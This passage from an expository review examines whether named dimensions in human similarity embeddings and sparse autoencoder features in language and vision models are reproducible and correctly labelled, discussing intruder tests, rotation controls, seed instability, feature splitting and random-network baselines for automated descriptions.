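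### Reification and the factor analysts' reply

Treating an abstraction as a real thing is called *reification*. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the charge of reification famous in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), a history of attempts to measure intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so factor analysis of test scores usually gives a large general factor. Gould objected to treating this factor as a thing in the head, partly because rotating the axes can replace it with several factors for separate abilities.

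If metal objects score highest on a column of the embedding, a researcher might infer that people have a mental dimension for metal. This can be reasonable, since scientists often infer things they can't observe directly. But the inference is a hypothesis about people, and it needs evidence beyond the model fit that produced the column.

In *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, Preacher and MacCallum (2003) reply that Armstrong showed only what happens when someone does factor analysis badly. They list six faults in Swift's method, of which the most important here is that he forced the factors to be uncorrelated. When they generated 10,000 boxes by Armstrong's rules, thickness and width correlated at 0.60, width and length at 0.37, and thickness and length at 0.22.

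They then analysed a reconstruction of the data with a method that allows correlated factors, and chose four factors instead of three. Thickness, width and length each had a loading above 1 on a separate factor (loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate) and no loading larger than 0.12 on any other. This is strong evidence against the claim that factor analysis couldn't recover the boxes' dimensions.

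Preacher and MacCallum's analysis is a weaker reply to the problem of naming. Their fourth factor still combined density with cost per pound, and adding a fifth didn't separate them. They reasonably blame the data, which had too few measurements related to each property. But an analyst who didn't know how the boxes had been made could still have called the factor "density" and been half wrong. They also chose four factors partly because that solution was the easiest to interpret. This is common practice, but it means that ease of interpretation is no longer independent evidence that the names are right.

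### Food, or things found in kitchens

Suppose the ten objects with the highest weights on a dimension are butter, cheese, eggs, bread, rice, onions, flour, milk, honey and pasta. Both "food" and "things found in kitchens" fit all ten. Here are invented weights for three columns that would all have these objects at the top, with butter representing the ten.

| Object | Food column | Kitchen column | Merged column |
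|---|---|---|---|
| Butter | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.83 |
| Candyfloss | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.85 |
| Toffee apple | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.71 |
| Frying pan | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| Kettle | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Ladder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The third column is the sum of the other two divided by √2, which is what the fit would produce if it merged them. Its top objects have both properties, so the name of either property will tend to look right when judged by the top objects of a merged column.

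To choose between "food" and "found in kitchens", we need objects that only one of the names describes. If candyfloss has a substantial weight and the kettle has none, "food" is the better name. If the weights are the other way round, "found in kitchens" is better. If both have middling weights, each name describes only part of the column. Researchers can do this check without new participants by looking below the ten highest-weighted objects, but they have to think of the rival name first. Five kinds of experiment can add to this check, and they are listed below roughly from weakest to strongest.

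### Spotting an intruder

In an intruder test, people see several objects with high weights on a dimension and one with a low weight, and pick the one that doesn't belong. Chang and colleagues made this test well known in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), a study of topic models, which group words into themes. They showed people a topic's five most probable words and one improbable word, and found that the models that best predicted new text did not always have the most coherent topics.

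Dima and colleagues' test with eight videos is the closest equivalent for similarity dimensions. People found the intruder far more often than chance, so the highest-scoring videos on a typical dimension had something visible in common.

If people can't find the intruder, the high-weight objects probably have no obvious property in common, and any confident name for the column is suspect. But participants never see the name, so the test can't distinguish between two names that both fit the objects shown. If the display contains seven of the ten foods and a ladder, people will pick the ladder whether the column measures food or things found in kitchens.

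An intruder that is more similar to the other items makes the test harder. For the food dimension, we could use the kettle, which has zero weight on that dimension but belongs in a kitchen. Strictly, though, that zero weight is already evidence against the label "found in kitchens". A single intruder can also stand out for an irrelevant reason, as candyfloss might because it is pink, so each dimension needs many different intruders.

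### Rating new objects

Ratings use more of the column, because people have to say how much of a property an object has. The 2020 object study and *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* collected ratings on scales defined by examples. In the action study, each person gave 560 ratings, and similarities based on the ratings correlated at 0.78 with similarities based on the weights (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.83).

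That correlation is a weak test of any one dimension. For every pair of videos among the 20, the researchers correlated the two videos' sets of 28 ratings, then compared the results with those from the model's weights. If all the dimensions contributed equally and independently, and people rated 27 of them perfectly but one at random, the overall correlation would still be about 27/28, or 0.96. To test a particular dimension, we would have to correlate its ratings with the model's weights on that dimension.

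The scales also had no names on them. To test the name, researchers could give one group only the word "food" and another group only the examples, then ask both to rate the same new objects. If both groups' ratings match the column equally well, the word conveys about as much as the examples. If the ratings from the word match less well, the word leaves something out or adds something that isn't in the column.

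Correlating people's ratings of how well a name fits each object with the column's weights would reveal a name that fits the top objects but not the rest. For example, people will rate a kettle as belonging strongly in a kitchen, but its weight in the food column is zero. The test would miss a wrong name whose ratings closely follow those of the right one. Suppose "food" ratings correlate with the column at 0.80 and with "kitchen" ratings at 0.90. If "kitchen" is related to the column only through food, its ratings should correlate with the column at 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. With 20 objects, a difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance.

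Adding raters wouldn't solve this, because the problem is the choice of objects. The action study chose its 20 videos at random, which is sensible for testing the whole embedding. To choose between two names, it is better to select objects that raters would score differently under each name.

### Predicting independent lists and ratings

Researchers can also test a dimension by comparing it with information that other people supplied for other purposes. This avoids the risk that participants learn from the examples what the researchers want. But many such tests use the whole embedding, so they can't support the label of a single dimension.

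Zheng and colleagues took the 100 most common properties from a published list and used the 49 SPoSE dimensions to predict which of 413 objects had each one. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that an object with the property gets a higher score than an object without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the median for SPoSE was 0.897. A 300-dimensional embedding derived from text also scored 0.897, although its columns are neither sparse nor non-negative and nobody had chosen them to be readable.

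We should expect this, because rotated columns would predict just as well, as they would in ordinary linear regression. The method penalises only the sum of the squared coefficients, which a rotation leaves unchanged. So rotating the SPoSE columns into 49 uninterpretable mixtures would have given exactly the same score.

The same is true of the study by Mahner and colleagues, who applied SRF to about 2.4 million word associations and used the resulting dimensions to predict people's ratings of words on nine scales. The correlations ranged from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for positivity. These results show that the embedding contains a lot of information about meaning, but not that any of its columns has the right name, because the regression penalises its coefficients in the same way.

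A test of a name has to use one column and one property. If we score all 15 objects in the food column above (the ten foods, candyfloss, the toffee apple, the frying pan, the kettle and the ladder), the AUC is 1.00 for "is food" and 0.86 for "is found in kitchens", but nearly all of the 0.86 comes from the ten objects that fit both names. Without them, "is food" still scores 1.00 and "is found in kitchens" drops to 0.17.

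Zheng and colleagues also predicted each column from the published properties, with the median correlation of 0.58 reported earlier. This comes closer to testing the names, because it shows which properties help predict each column. However, the correlation would not reliably reveal a mixed column. Suppose two unrelated columns have the same spread, and each correlates at 0.58 with its own prediction. If the properties that predict one are unrelated to the other, the sum of the columns will also correlate at 0.58 with the sum of the predictions. The sign of mixing would be two unrelated groups of useful properties, with properties such as "is an animal" in one and "is made of metal" in the other.

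Independent ratings can also test whether a higher weight in a column means more of the named property. If a column really measures how animal-like something is, a typical animal should usually have a higher weight than an unusual one. Zheng and colleagues compared typicality ratings with how close each object's whole row was to the average row for its category. The correlation was 0.69 for weapons but −0.14 for animals, which was not significantly different from zero. The result for animals is a reason to test the animal column separately, but it doesn't refute that column's name because the comparison used whole rows.

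A successful prediction supports a name more strongly if it could easily have failed. *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing* named one of its dimensions for what objects are used for "kitchen vs. office". The researchers predicted that dimensions about where objects are found would be related to activity near the parahippocampal gyrus, a part of the brain involved in processing places. When 26 people viewed the objects in a scanner, "kitchen vs. office" was related to activity there. This is modest evidence that the dimension concerns places and not just cooking. Other predictions failed, and the researchers explained some unexpected results only afterwards, so this one success shouldn't count for too much.

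### Learning a dimension from examples

The same study tested whether people could learn a dimension and apply it to objects they had not practised on. It used 80 objects that people handle, such as tools and utensils, and 15 dimensions. Each dimension had ten learners, who saw the objects' names rather than pictures. They knew whether the dimension concerned appearance, use or handling, but never saw its label.

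Two objects from the opposite ends of the dimension served as anchors. For "cooking vs. sports" these were a pepper grinder and a horn. The experiment had three phases:

1. Learners saw 20 objects, mostly from near the two ends, and read which anchor each one was closer to.
2. They sorted 50 objects themselves, including the first 20, and found out after each answer whether it was right.
3. They sorted all 80 objects without feedback. Thirty of these were new to the training.

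For the new objects, people chose the high anchor more often the higher an object scored on the dimension, as expected if they had learned the dimension and not just memorised the answers. This pattern tended to be weaker for the later dimensions, which account for less of the similarity between objects.

The researchers also tested two control dimensions, each with 30 people. One shuffled a real dimension's scores among the objects, and the other ranked the objects by how often their names appear in text. People could not extend either one to new objects. This shows that people can't learn just any ordering from the training, which makes their success with the real dimensions more impressive.

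A real dimension might still be easy to learn for a reason unrelated to its name. Learners could place a new object by judging which anchor it resembles more. That would work for any ordering that follows overall similarity, including a rotated dimension, but not for shuffled scores or word frequency. The dimensions came from multidimensional scaling, which places objects so that the distances between them reflect how dissimilar people judge them to be. Rotating the axes doesn't change those distances, so a rotated dimension would have been an important third control.

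The test can expose a column whose order follows no pattern that people can pick up, but it can't by itself show that a label is wrong, because no label appears in it. One solution would be to give another group only the label and ask them to sort the same new objects. If people trained on the food column correctly placed candyfloss at the high end and the kettle at the low end, while people given only the label "found in kitchens" did the reverse, that would count against the label. The training set must include some objects that fit only one of the two descriptions, "food" and "found in kitchens". If it contained only butter, bread and ladders, learners couldn't tell which rule to apply.

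### Changing the object

All the tests so far use unaltered objects, in which the named property occurs together with others. In an intervention, a researcher changes the named property in an image, keeps the rest of the image as similar as possible, and measures whether the object's weight changes. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used this approach in their comparison of people with neural networks. With a network, the researcher can enter the edited image and calculate its new weights directly.

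Testing the edited photograph with people requires new odd-one-out trials, but not a new embedding. We can keep the original objects' rows fixed and estimate only the new row, which is much easier than the full fit. With the other rows fixed, the logarithm of each choice probability is a concave function of the new weights, so the search can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best solution. In the original THINGS data, each object appeared in about 2,100 training trials. Four versions of a photograph would therefore need about 8,400 trials for similar precision, roughly the number that 30 average participants provided.

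A few well-chosen triplets could give an answer sooner. Suppose a fork has a weight of 1.2 on a dimension called "metallic" and a key has a weight of 1.0, so the dimension adds 1.2 to their similarity, which is otherwise zero. The fork's similarity to a wooden spoon is 1.5, all from other dimensions, and the key's similarity to the spoon is zero. The model predicts that 38% of people will pair the fork with the key. If an edit removes the fork's weight on "metallic", the prediction drops to 15%.

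To compare "metallic" with "grey and shiny", we replace the fork first with a rusty one, which is obviously metal but neither grey nor shiny, and then with one made of glazed grey ceramic. If "metallic" is right, about 38% should still pair the rusty fork with the key, and only 15% should pair the ceramic one with it. If "grey and shiny" is right, these percentages should be reversed. Sorting and rating would not separate these names if every metal object in the collection were grey and shiny.

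An intervention can change more than one property at once. Rust makes a fork look old and dirty as well as less shiny, so a change in the fork's weight on the dimension could have several causes. Researchers therefore need edits that change the same property in different ways, and edits that change other properties while leaving that one alone. Without the second kind, they might find that shininess affects the dimension but miss that colour affects it just as much.

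The task also limits which labels the data can support. People judge photographs without captions, and a chrome-plated plastic fork can look exactly like a steel one. If both forks get the same weight, the dimension may describe looking metallic, or being metal as far as people can tell. We can't determine which from judgments of photographs, so "looks metallic" is the safer label.

An intervention can also reveal a mixed dimension. In the earlier example of animal and tool columns rotated by 45 degrees, an edit that lowered an object's animal weight by 1 would lower Mixture 1 by 0.71 and raise Mixture 2 by 0.71. If edits that seem to change one property repeatedly change two columns at once, the axes may not match the properties people use. This inference requires that each edit change only one property, which is often hard to guarantee.

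### Names for random and rotated dimensions

People are good at finding something that a group of objects has in common, even when the objects were chosen at random. Suppose there are 20 independent broad properties, such as "made by people" or "fits in the hand", and half of all objects have each one. The probability that four random objects all share at least one property is about 72%. For ten random objects it is only 2%, but it rises to 68% if a label needs to fit just eight or more of them.

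Displays should contain more than a handful of objects, and readers should be suspicious of a name with exceptions. Real properties are not independent, and most are rarer than those assumed here, so the true figures will differ. Researchers can find them by asking people to name a mix of real and control dimensions without telling them which are which.

Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) show in *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis* that worthless factors can seem meaningful and be easy to interpret, so a good name is not enough. A measure of reliability would have exposed the factors in their example, but two thirds of the 46 recent papers they surveyed in six journals reported no such measure. Embedding studies now often report how well dimensions reappear across fits, which should expose many columns that contain only noise. But reliability doesn't measure how much people would agree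 on the name of a stable column with the wrong axes.

Two controls would help test whether a label is right. Shuffling a column's weights among the objects keeps the distribution of weights but destroys any pattern, so it would show how much people agree on names for arbitrary groups. Rotating the columns keeps every similarity but changes the axes, so it would show whether the published axes are easier to name than others that give the same similarities. The study of manipulable objects included a shuffled control for learning, but its participants were asked to name only the 15 real dimensions.

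A random rotation of all 49 columns would blend dozens of properties in each new column, and people would probably struggle to name the result. Rotating only two columns at a time is a more demanding comparison, because the resulting columns can be easy to name, as with the earlier mixture of animal and tool.

Suppose 60% of people agree on the most common name for a real column, 45% for a column from a two-way rotation and 15% for a shuffled one. The 45-point gap between the real and shuffled columns would be good evidence that people are responding to a pattern in the objects. Only the 15-point gap between the real and rotated columns would be evidence for the published axes, and sparsity might explain that gap. SPoSE and VICE are designed to produce sparse columns, and a column with a few high weights may be easier to name even if people don't use it to compare objects.

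## The same two problems in features extracted from neural networks

A language model turns each *token* (a word or part of a word) into a list of several hundred or more numbers, called *activations*. Each position in the list is a *neuron*. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activations in terms of *features*, which they hope will be easier to name. As with an object embedding, we can ask whether fitting the autoencoder again would give the same features, and whether the names describe them correctly.

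### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose each activation list has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). These directions make up its *dictionary*. In this example, the *encoder* scores each feature by multiplying the activations by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. For the activations (1.2, 1.6), the scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The autoencoder keeps only the highest score, which leaves the third feature active with a strength of 2. The *decoder* multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. This gives 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which matches the original activations exactly. For the activations (2, 0.1), the first feature has the highest score and the copy is (2, 0), with a squared error of 0.01. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions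 to make these errors as small as possible over millions of tokens.

This is a *TopK* autoencoder, where k is the number of features that can be active at once (here, one). An older type has no fixed limit, but sets negative scores to zero and puts an L1 penalty on the strengths, as SPoSE does on its weights. Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features and k = 64 on GPT-2, a small language model whose activation lists have 768 numbers.

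The feature strengths form a table with one row per token and one column per feature, much like an object embedding. The entries are nonnegative and mostly zero, and researchers name the columns only after training.

Researchers have to infer the similarity of two objects from noisy choices, but they can read a network's activations exactly, for as much text as they like. A shortage of data is therefore rarely the reason that features change from one fit to the next.

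The dictionary also has more features than the activation list has numbers, 21 times as many in the GPT-2 example. Many combinations of features therefore give the same activations. In the small example, 1.2 of the first feature plus 1.6 of the second also gives (1.2, 1.6), and only the limit on active features rules out this combination.

Finally, researchers can test a label directly in a network by switching the feature off and seeing how the output changes, whereas testing a label on people requires edited photographs and new judgements.

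### When a dictionary is unique

A is the dictionary, with one direction in each column, and f is the list of strengths, so the copy is Af. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which argues that researchers should prioritise consistent features, adapts a theorem about when A is unique. The theorem relies on the *spark condition*, which holds if no two different lists f and f′, each with at most k active features, give the same copy. In other words, among any 2k or fewer directions, none is a weighted sum of the others.

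The small dictionary above meets this condition for k = 1, because no direction in it is a multiple of another. It fails for k = 2, because (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 times the first direction plus 0.8 times the second.

If two dictionaries meet the condition and both reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations exactly, with at most k active features per activation, then by the theorem they contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. Unlike the uniqueness results for similarity matrices, this theorem does not require non-negativity.

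The theorem guarantees that a suitable set of k × C(n, k)² activation lists exists, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. That is 940,800 lists for 16 features and k = 3, and about 10³⁶³ for 16,384 features and k = 64. Far fewer can be enough in practice. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 lists of eight numbers from a known dictionary of 16 features with k = 3, and TopK autoencoders recovered the true directions with an average match of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty reached only 0.63, close to the roughly 0.6 expected from one-to-one matching of two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions.

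The more serious obstacle is that real autoencoders do not reproduce activations exactly. Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK autoencoders, for example, reproduce 89% of the variance in GPT-2's activations. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes a dictionary towards the theorem's conditions, which gives reason to hope for consistent features but does not guarantee them. Training can also stop at a suboptimal dictionary.

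### Different seeds, different features

An early paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024), found that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, but it compared only two seeds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got a very different result. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.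 Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with about 131,000 features.

Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active, but its best match in the second autoencoder was almost unrelated to it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

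Song and colleagues report an average match of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on the same language model and call this high consistency. In June 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues published a larger test with 96 autoencoders. For each feature, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs in which it reappeared, again with a cosine of at least 0.7.

| Study | Model | Features | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
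| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Share of features with a match in encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Share of features with a match in encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average cosine between matched directions | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average share of other runs with a match in the decoder | About 75% |

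### Why the figures differ

The 42% and the 0.80 are compatible because they measure different things. If 42% of features matched perfectly and the rest matched at 0.66, the average would be 0.80, but only 42% would count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule.

Song and colleagues' features probably did match more often, though. They report that 13,640 of their 16,383 matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Together with the average of 0.80, this implies that between 48% and 83% of the pairs were above 0.7. Their dictionary was half the size, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries share more features. They also compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test than requiring the encoder directions to match too.

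Song and colleagues also tried many training settings and kept those that gave the highest consistency across three runs. This is a fair way to find out how much consistency is achievable, but settings chosen for another reason, such as reconstruction accuracy, will probably give less.

The studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is more stable. Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent types and L1 less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the 2026 study, 81% of the features of an L1 autoencoder reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, compared with 52% for TopK with about the same number of active features. Song and colleagues' L1 autoencoders had many features that were almost never active, which may partly explain the disagreement. Training rarely adjusts such features, so they may stay near their random starting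 directions and lower the average match.

In the 2026 study, the L1 type reproduced only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Some of the L1 type's stability may therefore come from a stronger constraint, as with the penalties on object embeddings.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that the studies' different assumptions, goals and experimental settings make it hard to draw conclusions about how well sparse autoencoders work.

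### What the unstable features have in common

The features behind the 75% average were sharply divided. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run, 10% reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in the middle. With more training, the unstable group's share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

We would expect a floor like this if part of the dictionary were free to rotate. Suppose the activations for some topic vary in four dimensions, and four features span them. A rotation can produce four new directions that span the same dimensions, each with a cosine of 0.5 to every old one. Under the 0.7 rule, all four old features would count as having disappeared, although both dictionaries describe these activations equally well.

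Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic activations of 32 numbers each, built from 100 known features with eight active at a time. Eighty features had directions of their own, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Over repeated fits, the first 80 reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. The spark condition explains the result, since any three directions in a plane include one that is a weighted sum of the other two. Real networks may contain such cases. Earlier research on GPT-2 found a group of features that together represent the names of the weekdays as a circle, which has no natural axes.

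In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run occupied much the same region as those of another. This fits the rotation account, but the evidence is weaker than in the simulation because the region is large. By the researchers' measure, it has roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, so even a random region of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of any set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that rotation may not explain every unstable feature.

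They also tested how much the unstable features matter by switching features off. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Switching off the stable features still had a much larger effect on the accuracy of the copy and on GPT-2's prediction of the next token. The stability of half the dictionary is therefore somewhat reassuring for a researcher who wants to know what mostly drives the model's predictions. It is less reassuring for one who studies rare features, because in Song and colleagues' data the average match fell from 0.96 for the most frequently active features to 0.51 for the rarest.

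One remedy is to pool the features from several runs, remove near-duplicates and build a new dictionary from the features that reappear most often. After brief further training, Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionaries reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones. But some of the pooled features became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that the less stable directions help reconstruct the activations and are not just noise.

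### What changes when the dictionary grows

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some dictionary size gives the "canonical" features, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken into smaller ones. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

Larger dictionaries often replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. Leask and colleagues cite an example from earlier work, in which a single feature for base64 (a way of writing data as plain text) became three features in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. The SPoSE dimension that split into plants and green things did so when more judgements became available, but an autoencoder can split a feature in a similar way on the same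 data because the researcher has allowed it more features.

Besides splitting existing features, a larger dictionary can add new ones. Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstructions improved. They usually did when the inserted feature resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure".

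A larger dictionary can also combine properties that a smaller one keeps apart. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary of nine features can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. If "blue" and "square" point at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the L1 penalty is 2 for the separate features and 1.41 for a single "blue square" feature. The same 29% reduction leads SPoSE to merge similar columns. So if the network handles colour and shape separately, a larger dictionary could match the network's own features less closely.

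To find out whether real features are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. This autoencoder described each direction as a combination of about four more basic parts, drawn from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. When given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

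This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are related to broader ones, but weaker evidence that the network uses the broader ones. The parts account for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues sensibly recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one to suit the task, but this makes the number of features the researcher's choice rather than a fact about the network.

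### How language models describe features

Nobody can name tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers have automated the work. In the method that Steven Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, originally for single neurons, the steps are:

1. Collect passages in which the feature is active, and record its strength at each token.
2. Give them to a language model, which writes a description such as "days of the week".
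3. Give only the description and some passages to a language model, which predicts the strength at each token.
4. Use the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths as the score.

Suppose a feature has strengths of 8 on "Thursday", 6 on "Friday", and 0 on "bread" and "ran". Given the description "days of the week", the model predicts 10, 10, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.98 with the actual strengths. But the description "capitalised words" would produce the same predictions and score, unless the passages also contained a capitalised word that isn't a day, such as "London".

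Predicting every strength takes a lot of compute, so many studies now use one of two tests that need less. In *detection*, a language model uses the description to predict which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the feature.

### Descriptions that fail wider tests

The choice of passages can change the description completely. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. In a collection of questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the neuron seemed to respond to historical events or to sentences beginning with a date. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets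 and briefcases. Across four collections of text, the neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Two people independently looked for a pattern in each set of sentences, without knowing whether it held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. The comparison with random directions is close to the rotated control that is missing from the naming studies of object dimensions. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns in random directions to BERT placing sentences with similar meanings close together, so that the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble each other.

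*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some neurons may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, which are more likely to behave consistently, and uses a dataset that combines many kinds of text. The passages that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two of these kinds. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. More varied text helps, but the top passages still show only the high end of a neuron's activation range.

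In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 from the best-scoring 0.6%, all with a correlation of at least 0.8, and treated each as a claim that the neuron is active on exactly the words the description covers. Only 64% of the test cases that fitted a description activated the neuron, and the descriptions covered 50% of the cases that did activate it. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was not active on "Thursday" in one test sentence. The original scores did not predict accuracy on this test (correlation −0.1).

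The original score can miss such errors because it uses only ten passages, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages contains it. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing sentences with words that the description covers.

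They also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that affect the model's output. In one example, the prompt is "The year after 2023 is", and the researcher replaces a neuron's activation with its value for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answers no more often than swapping random neurons. Swapping neurons whose activity closely followed the relevant words changed the answers much more often, so the tasks could detect an effect when there was one.

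These results concern neurons. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly because neurons are so hard to describe, and an autoencoder's features may well be easier to describe accurately. But researchers studying autoencoders adopted the same kind of scoring.

### Features of networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the scoring to networks with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the random versions were the models before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained TopK autoencoders on every version, had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

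The random versions scored much like the trained ones, especially for the larger models. A control that gave every token fresh random numbers as input scored close to chance, so the method can produce bad scores.

A random network can have describable features because it still converts the same word into the same numbers each time. The word "small", for example, leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, and a feature can pick this up. In a random version of the largest model, "small" was the active token in all of one feature's top examples. A description of such a feature can be accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

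Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that did find a difference between trained and random networks. In one, the scores separated the two when the networks had a single layer. In the other, autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in their own smallest models. They stress that autoencoders may still find learned features in trained networks, since their result shows only that a high average score does not prove the features were learned.

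They recommend routinely reporting a random network as a baseline, along with a measure of how abstract the features are. Their measure is the spread of a feature's activity over different tokens. In random networks, most features respond to one token or a few. In trained networks, the spread increases in later layers, and some features respond to many different tokens and still have accurate descriptions. The measure is rough, because a feature that responds to unrelated tokens also has a wide spread.

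Gerasimov and colleagues' 2026 results confirm the problem and add another baseline, autoencoders trained on a random version of GPT-2. Descriptions of these autoencoders' features could still get high detection scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Checking whether features reappear with new seeds can therefore expose a failure that description scores miss. It can't show that a description is right, because a stable feature for the days of the week could still be mislabelled "capitalised words".

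Stability is related to what a feature responds to. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles and broad topics. GPT-5 was 88% accurate at predicting from the description alone whether a feature was stable.

### Dimensions that recur across vision models

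A feature that appears in many different networks is unlikely to depend on one network's seed or design. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in image models. For each of 162 models, they calculated the similarities between its representations of 22,248 photographs of the THINGS objects, then factorised the similarity matrix into 50 non-negative dimensions. They did not use sparse autoencoders because matching thousands of features across many networks is difficult.

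They matched the dimensions of every pair of models one to one and gave each dimension a universality score. The score is the average squared cosine between the dimension and its partners in the other models, adjusted so that a chance match scores about 0. The 8,100 scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The typical score for two fits to the same model was 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions vary noticeably from one model to another. Untrained networks scored close to 0, so the agreement does not come from the photographs or the factorisation alone.

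People then looked at the 64 top images for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged whether the images shared a type of object or idea, a visual appearance, both or neither. They saw no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions and in only 4% of the most universal ones. Among the most universal, 80% involved a type of object or idea. People are therefore far more likely to make sense of a dimension if it recurs across networks. But 64 images are only 0.3% of the collection, and the judges chose between four broad categories, so the experiment did not test whether any particular name fits a dimension.

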